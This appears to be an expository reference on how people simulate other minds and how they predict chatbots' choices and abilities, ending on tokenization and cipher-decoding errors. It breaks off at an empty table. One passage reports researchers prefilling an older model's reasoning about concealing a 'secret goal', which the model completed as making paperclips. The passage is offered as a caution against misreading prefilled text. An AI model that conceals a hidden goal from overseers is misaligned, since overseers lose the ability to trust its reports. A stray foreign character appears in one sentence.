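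Gordon, in *Simulation, Predictive Coding, and the Shared World*, describes how a simulator might reach another person's point of view. He distinguishes projecting *onto* other people, which imposes one's own view on them, from projecting *into* them, which means taking up their view. Simulation begins with the first and reaches the second through a series of corrections. He compares this to video compression. Successive frames of a film are nearly identical, so treating each frame as a copy of the last and recording the changes takes less space than storing every frame whole.

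Gordon considers three things the brain could do with its own beliefs and desires when it interprets someone else: suspend them all, keep them all, or keep them and change them as needed. He chooses the third. Suspending everything would waste information, since a person who sees somebody step round a puddle can use their own dislike of wet feet to interpret what they see, while keeping everything would leave no room for differences between people.

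Gordon's 2025 paper applies the idea to ignorance. In its example, a man absorbed in his phone walks into a deep puddle. The observer's planning system treats the puddle as a fact and, by default, as one available to everyone. To make the man's behaviour unsurprising, he suggests, the system disconnects this fact from its simulation of the man. If the man has a false belief, the system also adds an "as if" fact, such as that the path is dry. To attribute knowledge, the system only has to leave the facts as they are.

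Many differences between people disappear when they change places. A bear approaching someone else looks less threatening than a bear approaching oneself, but almost anyone in the other person's place would feel threatened. Gordon extends this to social roles such as waiter and diner, doctor and patient, or teacher and student. If most waiters act much alike, an observer can understand one by taking a waiter's point of view, without knowing anything about that particular person.

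All these corrections change the starting point and then rely on the simulator's own processes. They don't help with Frank, who passes over the cheaper bar because of how he decides, not because of his starting point. Gordon allows for individual differences, including in temperament. He thinks they were relatively rare in the small, close-knit groups people lived in for most of human history, where minor adjustments would have been enough. He concedes that simulating people from very different cultures would require "extensive corrections and adjustments". His own analogy suggests how much work this would take. When a film cuts to a new scene, the previous frame is little help, so the system has to store the new one almost from scratch.

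### Whether the corrections are free of theory

Gordon's simulator has to choose which corrections to make. The philosopher Daniel Weiskopf called this the problem of adjustment. A dissertation chapter, *Deflationary Naturalism about Belief*, examines it using the example of two hikers, Sam and Tom.

In the simplest case, Tom turns and runs. Sam looks up the trail, sees a grizzly bear, feels afraid, and understands why Tom ran without having to correct for anything. In the next case, the bear is heading towards Tom and away from Sam, so Sam has to imagine how it looks from where Tom is standing. Then Tom surprises Sam by walking on towards a bear twenty feet ahead. Tom is short-sighted, so Gordon would have Sam imagine that his own sight is blurred. Finally, Tom runs from a Newfoundland, a friendly breed of dog, and Sam imagines that the dog looks like a grizzly.

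Each correction makes sense of what Tom did. The chapter objects that Gordon never explains why Sam would try these corrections and not others. Infants follow other people's gaze and imitate their expressions, so Sam may do something similar automatically. But Gordon offers no evidence of a mechanism that makes people imitate someone else's poor eyesight.

To give Gordon an easier case, the chapter puts a boulder between Tom and the bear. Sam now only has to imagine standing where Tom is and looking at the boulder. But something still has to lead him to imagine standing there. The simplest explanation is that Sam knows that people avoid the dangers they can see, and that what they can see depends on where they are. This is the kind of general information about minds that Nichols and Stich put into their detection mechanisms.

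The chapter adds that someone with this information could explain Tom's behaviour without simulating him. It sets out the two ways of reaching the explanation side by side, roughly as follows.

| Step | Using simulation | Using information about knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | People run from danger. | People run from danger. |
| 2 | Tom is approaching a dangerous bear. | Tom is approaching a dangerous bear. |
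| 3 | I act to avoid a danger only if it is present. | People act to avoid only the dangers they know about. |
| 4 | Speaking as Tom: there is no dangerous bear here. | The bear is out of Tom's sight, so he doesn't know about it. |
| 5 | Tom walks on because he believes there is no dangerous bear. | Tom walks on because he believes he is safe. |

The right-hand column shows that Sam could do without simulation, but not that people reason this way. For evidence that they do, *Deflationary Naturalism about Belief* cites research on children. Children who connect seeing with knowing at three can't explain the connection until they are four or five. Burr and Hofer found a stage at which children can explain it but still fail tests like Maxi's. Children therefore seem to have some information about seeing and knowing before they can handle false beliefs, and they could use it to decide what to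 correct. According to the chapter, though, the order alone doesn't prove that they use it this way.

Gordon could reply that Sam uses failed predictions to choose how to adjust the simulation. If Sam expects Tom to run and Tom walks on, Sam is surprised, searches for a change to the simulation that makes Tom's behaviour unsurprising, and keeps it. But many changes would do this. Tom may be short-sighted or behind a boulder, he may know that the bear is tame, or he may want a photograph.

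*Mindreading as asynchronous coordination* (Apperly, Devine and Butterfill, 2026) illustrates the general problem with Maxi and his chocolate. Maxi might believe that the chocolate is in the blue cupboard, or that it is there every day except Thursdays. Ruling out every such alternative could take infinitely many observations, and in practice a mindreader has very few. Mindreaders therefore also rely on background assumptions, for example that Maxi has the same expectations as everyone else about how objects behave. Apperly and colleagues think that people learn these assumptions by interacting with others, and that an assumption is good partly because other people, including Maxi, would accept it.

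Sam may consider eyesight before bravery simply out of habit, and to that extent Gordon is right that correction is a skill. But when Sam imagines a blur, he represents Tom as short-sighted, even if he never puts the thought into words. If Tom saw the bear perfectly well and wanted a photograph, that representation is wrong. Sam therefore has a correcting theory, though a very small one that covers only Tom on that path.

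Sam needs more general information if he has to correct a prediction before anything has gone wrong. Suppose a stranger takes off a pair of thick glasses to clean them just as a bear comes out of the trees. Tom's odd behaviour gave Sam a reason to change the simulation, but the stranger hasn't done anything odd. Sam has to connect thick glasses with poor eyesight to predict that the stranger will stay put.

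Gordon suspects that many generalisations about people are products of projection. He accepts that people tend to avoid puddles, but he doubts that he learned this by watching them. More likely, he projected his own desire to stay dry. When he wonders whether a runner in a hundred-metre race would go round a puddle, he has no rule to consult and weighs his own competing desires. People may well arrive at many of their generalisations this way. But a generalisation drawn from one's own case can't correct for people who are different. If Maria infers from her own habits that people compare prices, she will make the same mistake about Frank as before. To correct it, she needs other information, such as Frank's past behaviour or what his friends say about him.

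### Heal's limit on simulation

Heal gives simulation a smaller role, restricting it to rationally intelligible steps between mental states with contents. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she uses the effect of a drug as an example of something outside this limit. A drug's effect on someone's mind doesn't follow rationally from the contents of their beliefs, so predicting it requires information about how the drug affects people.

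Drugs can make two kinds of correction necessary. If a tablet has taken away Frank's taste for beer, Maria needs to know this to change the pretend desire, and she can simulate the rest. If the tablet has made him reckless, his beliefs and desires may be the same as before, but he gets from them to a decision differently, so she has to alter the process or adjust the result. On Heal's view, she needs a theory in both cases, but she can still simulate ordinary reasoning without one.

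This division works less well when two people reason differently and no drug is involved. Frank's habit of taking the first place that will do is intelligible, since it saves time and trouble, and so is Maria's habit of comparing prices. Both lead from the same beliefs and desires to a decision by steps that anyone can follow. Heal's restriction identifies the steps that people can simulate, but it doesn't determine which of several intelligible steps a particular person will take.

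Stich and Nichols complained that Heal lacked an independent standard of rationality. Even with an agreed standard, a mindreader would need further assumptions, because people meet it only some of the time. Apperly and colleagues make this point against Donald Davidson, whose theory of interpretation requires the target to be ideally rational. Suppose that Maxi prefers chocolate to cake, cake to fruit, and fruit to chocolate. If he is rational, at least one of these preferences must be a mistake, but rationality alone can't determine which, since reversing any one of them would make all three consistent. The mindreader has to decide which preferences are really Maxi's and which to treat as a slip. Apperly and colleagues think this decision depends on practical considerations, such as what people in the mindreader's culture would accept. If so, mindreaders need theory even for some of the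 reasoning that Heal reserved for simulation.

### A theory of how minds vary

A mindreader could also store information about how minds differ. In Mind-space, a proposal of this kind by Conway, Catmur and Bird, each mind has a position in a space whose dimensions are the ways minds vary. The mindreader uses a person's position in the space, as well as their situation, to work out what they are likely to think.

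For Maria, one dimension might be how many options a person compares before choosing, with her near one end and Frank near the other. She then knows which feature of the simulation to change, in which direction and roughly how far, all of which Gordon's account left open. She can also use this dimension to predict strangers. If a man at the next table orders without opening the menu, she may place him near Frank and expect him to choose a bar quickly too.

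She could be wrong in several ways. Frank may have been in a hurry on the one day she watched him, in which case she has misjudged how hasty he is. Ordering without a menu may be a sign of a regular customer rather than a hasty one. Or there may be no general dimension of hastiness, because people who choose a bar in a second may spend weeks choosing shoes. The first mistake is only about Frank, but the last is about how human minds vary, so it would affect her predictions about everyone.

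A theory of this sort can guide simulation or replace it. Maria could use Frank's position to decide how to run her own decision-making system, for example by making herself stop at the first acceptable option. This is close to Gordon's transformation, except that stored information guides it. She could also infer from his position that he will go into the café, without running her own decision-making system.

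Inference is sometimes the only way to correct for a difference between minds. People can pretend to be hastier or more ignorant than they are, but a weak chess player can't find a grandmaster's moves by pretending to be a grandmaster, because the player has no stronger process to run. The player can still know that a grandmaster won't overlook a simple checkmate, and so can predict some moves they couldn't have found.

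### What people do when others differ

Epley and colleagues (2004) and Tamir and Mitchell describe how people combine these methods when they judge others, starting with their own response and then adjusting it to allow for differences. On this view, when people adjust too little, their judgements should err towards their own response.

Some of the egocentric errors described earlier fit this pattern, such as those of the well-fed shoppers and of the owners and buyers. The married couples fit it less well, because their mistake seems to come more from a general belief about selfishness than from insufficient adjustment. People probably make both kinds of mistake, as one would expect if they use both methods.

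According to Ames (2004), people project their own states onto those they take to be like themselves, and rely on stereotypes for those they take to be different. A stereotype is a correcting theory about a group, and it can easily be false. If Ames is right, people also have to judge how similar a target is before they decide whether to simulate them. Jackson's claim that simulators must assume similarity is true of people who project only onto those they take to be similar, though not of people who project onto everyone by default. People who project selectively can also misjudge similarity, and simulate a stranger who merely dresses as they do.

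Evidence that people reuse their own planning systems to interpret others doesn't settle how they correct for differences in beliefs or temperament. Gordon cites experiments on motor contagion, in which watching someone else's movement interferes with one's own. The interference is much stronger when the movement is directed at a visible goal. He infers that planning one's own actions and interpreting other people's compete for the same resources. That is a reasonable inference about movements, but it doesn't explain how an observer allows for differences between minds.

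He also cites a review by Phillips and colleagues, which reports that some individuals, including young children and non-human primates, can attribute knowledge but not belief, and that none can do the reverse. We would expect this if attributing knowledge means leaving the facts as they are and attributing a false belief takes extra steps. A theory-theorist could equally say that knowledge is the simpler concept and children learn it first. Neither explanation covers differences in how people decide.

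The similarity condition also applies to both groups. If autistic and non-autistic people differ in how they move or decide, each group should find it harder to simulate members of the other. A non-autistic observer's failure to understand an autistic person would then be no more a deficit in one of them than in the other. This is a reason to study how non-autistic adults read the movements of autistic people, as Edey and colleagues did in 2016, as well as the reverse.

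### How much weight to give a theory

If people start from their own response and correct it with a theory, one can calculate how far they should trust the theory. The following illustration is this reference's own. Suppose that Maria wants to predict how crowded Frank will find the café, on a scale from 0 to 100. Let *s* be the rating she would give herself, *t* the rating Frank would give, and *u* her correcting theory's estimate of *t*. She gives the theory a weight *a* between 0 and 1. Her prediction is

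*s* + *a*(*u* − *t* + *t* − *s*) = *s* + *a*(*u* − *s*).

The longer version separates the two parts of the correction: *t* − *s* is the real difference between Frank and Maria, and *u* − *t* is the theory's mistake. Maria doesn't know *t*, but she doesn't need to, because it cancels out. Subtracting *t* from the prediction gives her error:

(1 − *a*)(*s* − *t*) + *a*(*u* − *t*).

For example, suppose her own rating is 70, Frank's is 30 and the theory's estimate is 40. If she gives the theory a weight of 0.5, she predicts 55, which is 25 too high. Twenty of those points come from her own response, which she has only half corrected, and five come from the theory. A weight of zero would remove the theory's mistakes but leave an error of 40.

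Now write *D* for *s* − *t*, and suppose that the theory's errors average zero, with a standard deviation of σ. The average of Maria's squared error is then (1 − *a*)²*D*² + *a*²σ². It is smallest when

*a* = *D*² / (*D*² + σ²).

The table gives the best weight for a theory with σ = 10. "Typical error" means the square root of the average squared error.

| Difference between Maria and Frank (*D*) | Best weight on the theory | Typical error using only her own response | Typical error using only the theory | Typical error with the best weight |
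|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.20 | 5 | 10 | 4.5 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 10 | 10 | 7.1 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 20 | 10 | 8.9 |
| 40 | 0.94 | 40 | 10 | 9.7 |

Maria does best to rely mainly on her own response when the other person is very like her, but gains almost nothing by consulting it when the person is very different. As the difference grows, more of her remaining error comes from the theory. At the best weight, the theory's share of the average squared error equals the weight she gives it, so it rises from a half when *D* is 10 to 94 per cent when *D* is 40. The lower the weight, the more simulation is protected from false theories, but the best weight is low only for people similar to her.

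The calculation assumes that responses fit on a single numerical scale, which a choice between a café and a bar doesn't. It also assumes that Maria knows her own response exactly, although people often mispredict what they would do. It squares errors, so large ones count for much more than small ones. Maria also needs to know *D* to find the best weight, but if she knew it exactly, she could work out Frank's rating without a theory. She could more realistically treat *D* as the typical difference between her and people of a certain kind. The formula still holds in that case if the theory's errors are unrelated to how much each person differs from her.

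The assumption that the errors average zero is doubtful for stereotypes, which may be wrong in the same direction every time. If a theory overstates everyone's rating by 20 points, it adds 10 points to the prediction at a weight of 0.50 and nearly 19 at a weight of 0.94. More observations of the same kind of people wouldn't help Maria unless she used them to revise the theory.

A theory is also probably less accurate about unfamiliar people than about familiar ones. Maria has probably had more practice with people like herself and her friends. If σ grows in proportion to *D*, the best weight stays at 0.50 however different the target is, and the typical error also grows in proportion to *D*. At *D* = 40, the typical error would be about 28 points, almost three times as large as in the table.

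## How people predict AI systems from their own case

Suppose Maria is guessing whether the chatbot on her phone can multiply two four-digit numbers. She might use simulation: she tries the multiplication herself, finds it hard and expects the chatbot to get it wrong. She might instead remember that most people find long multiplication hard, and so apply a stereotype of people to a machine. Or she might use a theory of machines, reasoning that a chatbot is a computer and computers are good at arithmetic. *How humans form beliefs about conversational AI*, an article in the online psychology magazine In-Mind, uses the phrase "theory of machine".

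*Position* (2024), a paper on exaggerated claims about AI, quotes Epley and colleagues' 2007 view that people judge unfamiliar agents by what they know about humans in general or about themselves, because that knowledge comes to mind most easily. Experiments with AI systems mostly support this, but it is harder to tell which kind of knowledge people are using.

### Predicting what a chatbot will choose

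*Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (He, Shorrer and Xia, 2025) comes closest to separating the two. In January 2025, 300 people in the United States made nine choices for small sums of money, such as how many of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. They then predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot instructed to choose for a busy human user. They saw the exact instructions and earned a bonus for each prediction within 10 per cent of the correct answer. They were not told that the chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o. In September, a different 300 people made the same choices and predicted what other participants would choose.

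| Problem | People's average choice | Average prediction about the chatbot | GPT-4o's average choice | Slope, predicting the chatbot | Slope, predicting people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens bet out of 100, with a 35% chance of tripling the bet | 32.0 | 36.5 | 11.8 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Tokens given away out of 100 | 27.3 | 31.7 | 48.9 | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| The same, if the stranger gets double | 28.9 | 32.6 | 64.0 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
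| Guess at two-thirds of everyone's average guess, from 0 to 100 | 50.7 | 48.6 | 24.1 | 0.40 | 0.44 |
| Rate of cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The first three columns of numbers come from the January experiment. The slopes measure how much predictions varied with the predictor's own choice. A slope of 0.35 means that someone who gave away 10 tokens more than average expected the chatbot to give away 3.5 more.

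On all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. In the bet, people expected the chatbot to risk slightly more than they did, but it risked far less. Generous people also expected a more generous chatbot. This pattern also appeared in a new problem about giving away some of 200 tokens, so people weren't just repeating remembered answers. Their choices in each of the other giving problems explained between a tenth and a fifth of the variation in predictions for the new problem, while their bets explained less than 4 per cent.

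He and colleagues describe a prediction with a formula. Let *x* be the predictor's own choice, *m* the average person's choice and *y* the chatbot's choice. The prediction is then

ρ*x* + (1 − ρ)*m* + *r*(*y* − *m*),

where ρ measures how far people project their own choice and *r* how far they allow for the chatbot's difference from the average person. If people started from their own choice and adjusted part of the way towards the chatbot's real one, ρ and *r* would add up to 1. In the data they add up to between 0.28 and 0.60. Careless answers could make ρ look too small, but on the six problems where the researchers could correct for this, the sum was still no higher than 0.66. People therefore gave considerable weight to something other than their own response and the truth about GPT-4o. The likeliest candidate is a belief about what people in general would choose.

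Guessing could produce similar predictions. In the number game, the average person chose 51, so anyone who simply guessed the middle of the scale would seem to be treating the chatbot as human. The giving problems are better evidence because people's predictions were well below the midpoint. They predicted that GPT-4o would give away 32 of its 100 tokens, but it gave away almost exactly half.

The slopes don't prove that people simulated the chatbot either. The slopes for predicting other people were of similar size, so participants may have used their own choice to estimate what people do and then applied that estimate to the chatbot. Having the same participants predict both would test this. If two participants make the same prediction about other people but different predictions about the chatbot, each in line with their own choice, they are probably projecting onto it directly. Participants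 may also have reasoned that a helpful assistant gives its user what the user wants, and imagined a user like themselves. That would be a sensible theory of machines, but the instructions gave the chatbot no information about the user's tastes.

Some of these results depend on the model. He and colleagues also gave the problems to three other systems. Out of 100 tokens, the smaller GPT-4o-mini gave away 31, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave away 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave away none. The prediction of 32 was therefore very close for GPT-4o-mini and far off for the others, and no theory about AI in general could have predicted all four correctly. All four models are now old, and newer ones may behave more as people expect. The slopes should stay relevant for longer, because people with different tastes made different predictions about the same answer, and they can't all be right whatever the model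 does.

The errors also don't show that GPT-4o lacks desires, since the students who mispredicted their own selling price for a mug still had desires about mugs.

Errors like these can still lead to large losses for someone who lets a chatbot choose for them. In the researchers' model, the loss grows with the square of the distance between the chatbot's choice and the best one, so a person who perceives 15 per cent of the distance expects only about 2 per cent of the loss. Suppose this person loses 1 on average if they choose without studying the problem, and more than that if they study it. If a chatbot is off by 8, using it would mean a loss of 64. They expect a loss of 1.44, and rightly avoid it. If the developer improves the chatbot so that it is off by only 6, they expect a loss of 0.81, start using it and lose 36, so the improvement leaves them worse off.

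### Expecting machines to struggle where people do

*Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) studied predictions about ability. Dreyfuss and Raux measured the difficulty of 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82 per cent of the problems, compared with 67 per cent for the average person, but it did relatively badly on the ones people found easy. Overall, a problem's difficulty for people was unrelated to whether ChatGPT solved it.

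The researchers then asked 222 people to predict whether a randomly chosen person would solve a given problem, and 911 others to predict whether ChatGPT would. Both groups expected less success on problems that people find harder. The slope of predicted success against human difficulty was −0.65 for a person and −0.32 for ChatGPT, but the correct slope for ChatGPT was close to zero.

People made some correction, since difficulty mattered only half as much when the target was a machine. The averages could mean that everyone corrected by about half, or that half of them treated ChatGPT as a person while the rest ignored difficulty altogether.

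They also don't show where the participants' sense of difficulty came from. One participant might try a problem, struggle with it and expect ChatGPT to struggle too. Another might expect the same because the problem involves fractions and they remember that people find fractions hard. Researchers could separate the two by looking at problems that a participant gets wrong but most people get right. Someone who simulates ChatGPT should expect it to fail these, while someone who relies on a stereotype should expect it to succeed, at least if they know that other people find the problems easy.

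Participants also learned how their target had done on another problem and could revise their prediction. They lost more confidence after a failure on an easy problem than on a hard one, and gained more after a success on a hard problem than on an easy one. This is harder to explain by simulation alone. People may learn how hard a problem is by attempting it themselves, but to predict one result from another they also need a small theory, namely that both results depend on a single ability. That theory works fairly well for schoolchildren but would have misled anyone who applied it to ChatGPT 3.5.

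Dreyfuss and Raux found a similar reaction outside mathematics, with Dewey, a chatbot that gives parenting advice. They showed about 900 current or expecting parents real mistakes Dewey had made. Half saw mistakes that a person might make, and the other half saw stranger ones that other parents had rated as equally useless. If a parent asks which car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is an understandable mistake, while advice on baby food is a strange one. The strange mistakes reduced people's belief in Dewey's accuracy by 80 per cent more. When the researchers offered a link to either the chatbot or some articles, 39 per cent of those who had seen strange mistakes chose the chatbot, compared with 49 per cent of the others.

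All the mistakes came from the same chatbot, which mostly gave useful answers, so the two groups had no good reason to reach such different opinions of it. It would be reasonable, though, to worry about a friend who answered a question about car seats with advice on baby food. The parents seem more likely to have relied on a stereotype than on simulation, but a parent might also have imagined how confused they would have to be to give such an answer.

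ChatGPT 3.5's results are out of date, because later models are far better at mathematics. Dreyfuss and Raux say that they weren't trying to describe the best models. If a model solves nearly every problem in the set, people who expect it to fail the hard ones will be too pessimistic. But people may well still judge which problems are hard for a machine by which are hard for humans, a habit the researchers measured in people rather than in the model.

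### From one answer to the next

If people only projected their own abilities, they should expect a machine to do about as well as they do. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports that people tend to overestimate AI systems' performance relative to their own, and that they expect an AI system's abilities to be correlated even after seeing evidence that they aren't. These are beliefs about machines, or about clever agents in general, and people can't derive them from their own case.

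Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, studied such expectations on a larger scale. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, then saw how it had answered a different question and could change their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements about questions from 79 tasks, ranging from chemistry to moral philosophy.

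For most random pairs of questions, the AI system's answer to one did not change what people expected on the other. When people did change their minds, they did so in consistent ways. Vafa and colleagues trained BERT, a small language model from 2018, to predict which pairs would change people's minds. Given one pair that did and one that didn't, BERT picked the right one 81 per cent of the time. Predictions based only on whether the AI system had got the earlier question right were correct 60 per cent of the time.

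The researchers also quote some of the reasons people gave. One participant wrote, "This question is just math, it should know." Another supposed that the model had a database of questions with answers, and a third faulted the model because it "had a problem with an easy question". The remarks about mathematics and databases reflect a theory of machines that fits a calculator or a search engine better than a language model of the time. Llama 2, for example, which Meta released in 2023, worked out an economic quantity correctly and then got a short piece of arithmetic wrong. The remark about an easy question sounds more like a stereotype about people. A few quotations can't show how common each way of thinking was, and people may invent reasons afterwards.

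Vafa and colleagues used their model of human judgement to compare eight language models. Let *b* be a person's estimated probability that a language model will answer correctly. A prediction scores *b* if the language model is right and α(1 − *b*) if it is wrong, where α is high for someone to whom mistakes matter a great deal. The researchers then rescale the average to lie between 0 and 1. GPT-4 had the best score of the eight (0.569) when α = 1, but the worst (0.379) when α = 99, which suits someone who would use a language model only if they were 99 per cent sure it would answer correctly.

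People were badly overconfident about every model's failures, and only slightly more so about GPT-4's. At α = 99, the score depends almost entirely on how confident people were about questions the model got wrong. The best score at that setting was 0.392, for Alpaca, a much weaker model. Judging by the scores, people gave each model about a 60 per cent chance of correctly answering the questions it got wrong.

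In a smaller survey, which covered only school chemistry and logic puzzles, Vafa and colleagues told people that the answers came from either humans or AI systems, but not which. People's confidence was a better guide to whether a human would get the next question right than to whether a language model would. Their assumptions therefore fitted humans better, as one would expect if they had learned them from humans. But they couldn't correct for differences between humans and machines, because they didn't know when they were judging a machine.

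A variation on this survey could test whether people predict language models from a stereotype of people or from a theory of machines. Researchers could show all participants the same answers, but tell half that a person wrote them and half that a language model did. Participants who use the stereotype should revise their expectations in the same way whichever they are told. Those who think of language models as calculators should be more surprised by an arithmetic mistake when told that a model made it.

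### Whether people get better at it

If Maria's predictions improve when she learns about chatbots, she is probably using what she has learned as a correcting theory. But merely using chatbots seems to help little. He et al. found that people who used AI tools at least two days a week projected their own choices about as much as everyone else and predicted GPT-4o's choices no more accurately. The same was true of people who paid for a subscription. These comparisons were between people who already differed, so they don't rule out a small benefit from experience. A large benefit would be surprising, though, because someone who uses a chatbot to write emails never finds out how it divides tokens with a stranger.

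The 11 per cent of participants who copied text from the experiment's web page made errors about 15 per cent smaller than those of the other participants. Some of them may have pasted the problem into a chatbot. If so, they ran a machine like the target instead of relying on simulation or theory, much as an engineer tests a model plane in a wind tunnel.

Users may also learn little because their expectations affect what they think happened. If they remember a failure as a success, they see no reason to correct their expectations. *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (2026) concludes that people's evaluations of language models reflect their expectations more than the models' performance. Participants reported how confident they were that they could reproduce a target image with a chatbot, and afterwards how well they thought they had done.

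Clear feedback seems to work better. In another of Dreyfuss and Raux's experiments, 117 people chose 60 times whether to give a mathematics problem to a human or an AI system, and learned each time whether their pick had solved it. Humans solved 78 per cent of the problems marked blue and 23 per cent of those marked green, while the AI system solved 66 per cent of each. At the end, participants decided which of the two should handle each colour from then on.

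| | AI system with a name and human-like presentation | AI system presented as a "black box" |
|---|---|---|
| Chose humans for blue and AI for green (the best choice) | 55% | 73% |
| Chose AI for both | 34% | 15% |

More than half of each group found the best arrangement, so many people can learn that a machine's strengths differ from a human's. Presenting the machine as human-like made this harder to learn, although everyone had the same opportunity. This agrees with Ames's view that people project mainly onto those who seem like themselves. Each group had fewer than 60 people, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

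Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, looked for the same benefit across 74 earlier studies of people working with AI advice. Only ten of these told participants the correct answer after each case. The researchers compared the performance of a person and an AI system together with that of the better of the two alone, using a standardised difference. The pair did 0.31 worse than the better partner when participants got the AI's explanations without the correct answers, and 0.30 better when they got both, though the私second estimate is uncertain enough to be compatible with no gain. An explanation gives people a theory of what the system is doing, and it seems to help mainly when they can check it against results.

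None of the 74 studies varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so other differences between the studies may explain the pattern. The studies also measured how well people and machines performed together, which a person could improve by learning when to trust their own answer, without getting better at predicting the machine.

Improving through feedback doesn't always require much of a theory. Participants who learned to give green problems to the AI system only needed to believe that it did better on them. That belief is a correcting theory, but it wouldn't help with problems that have no colours. A better test would be to tell people that a certain model's success doesn't depend on how hard a problem is for humans, then ask them to predict how it will do on problems they haven't seen. If they use this information, difficulty should affect their predictions less. It would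 be even more revealing to tell another group, falsely, that problems hard for people are even harder for the model. If that group's predictions got worse, ignorance about the machine would be distorting prediction in the way Stich and Nichols expected if people were using a theory.

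## Correcting a prediction about a language model

Frank has carved a wooden bear and sends Maria a note in a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. Decoded, the note reads "I am at the café with the bear". The shift is 12, so "bear" appears as "nqmd". Maria knows the shift. She plans to paste the note into the chatbot on her phone and wants to predict whether the chatbot will decode it correctly.

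She starts by asking what she would do. She would count each letter back twelve places, which would be slow but not difficult. If she miscounted, she would probably get something like "bfar", notice that it wasn't a word and try again. The rule is the same for every word and every shift, so she expects "bear" to be as easy as "beer", and a shift of 12 to be as easy as a shift of 13. She therefore predicts that if the chatbot can decode notes at all, it will decode this one as well as any other.

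That prediction would have been wrong for several language models. Maria can correct it in the same order she would use for a prediction about Frank, starting with the inputs.

### What the model receives

Maria imagines someone reading her request, but a language model receives a text and produces a likely continuation. Companies that run chatbots format the text as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, so that the continuation is the assistant's reply. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) describe giving Claude Opus 4.6, a model made by their employer Anthropic, the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without this format. It continued with lines of technical settings, as if the words came from a programmer's notebook file. A person who found the same words on a scrap of paper would still recognise a request. "Someone has asked me for a poem" is therefore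 a poor pretend input when the model receives only those words, but a reasonable one when they appear in a dialogue.

A model's context is the text it receives before it answers. The context includes Maria's request, earlier messages in the conversation and often some instructions from the company that she never sees. Maria knows about Frank's carving, but unless she mentions it, nothing in the context suggests a bear. She has to quarantine this knowledge, as she did with the notice on the café counter. In one way this is easier than it was with Frank, because the company could in principle show her the whole context, whereas Frank might have heard about the beer from a friend. But she also has to allow for what the model learned in training, which nobody can give her in a short list.

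The context can also include words attributed to the assistant that someone else wrote. Marks and colleagues started a piece of reasoning for an older model, Claude Opus 4, with half a sentence about taking care not to reveal its secret goal. The model completed the sentence by giving the goal as making paperclips, a stock goal of dangerous machines in stories about AI. Someone who didn't know that the researchers had written the first half might mistake their words for the model's and wrongly conclude that it wanted to make paperclips.

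Maria also imagines the chatbot reading letters, but software first splits the text into tokens, which may be words, parts of words or single characters, and gives the model a number for each. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), an introduction for researchers, explains that the usual method learns its tokens from how often pieces of text occur. A common word may be one token, while "nqmd" is probably several. According to the guide, language models until recently couldn't count the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as tokens rather than as a row of letters.

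Models split words differently. *How Long Is a Piece of String?* (2026) reports that "antidisestablishmentarianism" is nine tokens for Claude but five for Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. If Maria learns how one chatbot splits words and assumes another does the same, she may get the input wrong again.

She may also describe the tokens correctly but misjudge what they explain. *CharBench* (2025), a set of tests on the letters in words, found that a model's success at counting a letter depended strongly on how many times the letter occurred, and less on how the word was split into tokens. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that were each a single token. GPT-3.5 spelled 99.8 per cent correctly and GPT-4 99.9 per cent. These models could evidently recover the letters from the tokens, so tokens alone can't explain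 their mistakes with letters.

"Strawberry" is no longer a good test. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) reports that by November 2025, the most advanced models answered the question correctly when asked directly, but small variations, such as adding an extra r to the word, could still cause mistakes. It also offers evidence that developers had trained recent models on this question. If so, a correct answer shows very little about how a model handles letters. The mistakes came from a few deliberate attempts to make the models fail, so they don't show how often such mistakes happen.

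### Probable and improbable answers

Even with the right inputs, Maria is still imagining someone who counts back through the alphabet. McCoy and colleagues proposed starting instead with the problem a system developed to solve, an idea they took partly from biology. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds and have to find them months later, and they remember places better than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. Language models developed by predicting the next word of internet text. McCoy and colleagues therefore expected them to do better on tasks that are common in such text, and when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even when neither should matter.

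They explained the second expectation with Bayes' rule. If *c* is the coded text and *m* is a possible message, then

P(*m* | *c*) is proportional to P(*c* | *m*) × P(*m*).

P(*c* | *m*) measures how well the message fits the coded text, and P(*m*) measures how common the message is in general. If a model applied the cipher perfectly, only one message would fit, and it wouldn't matter how common that message was. If it applies the cipher imperfectly, several messages fit to some degree, and the more common ones have an advantage.

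Suppose that "nqmd" fits "bear" 20 times better than it fits "beer", but that "beer" is 100 times more common after "I am at the café with the". The odds are then 5 to 1 in favour of "beer". If a better model raised the first figure to 1,000, the odds would be 10 to 1 in favour of "bear". McCoy and colleagues claim only that language models' mistakes should follow the pattern this calculation predicts, not that the models carry it out.

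To test this, they took 100 sentences from a news service and made less probable versions by replacing some of the words with others that had the same number of letters and tokens. They then made even less probable versions by shuffling the words. GPT-4 had to decode the sentences from a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places. It correctly decoded 51 per cent of the most probable sentences and 13 per cent of the least probable.

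In another test, McCoy and colleagues replaced a single word with a similar but unlikely one. One coded sentence asked whether some people were building "a bridge of their owl", and GPT-4 decoded the last word as "own". Both models gave the expected word more often than the correct one. Maria should therefore worry that an older model would turn Frank's "bear" into "beer". She wouldn't notice that mistake as she would "bfar", because "beer" makes sense.

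The researchers also compared common and rare versions of the same task.

| Task | Common version | GPT-4 correct | Rare version | GPT-4 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
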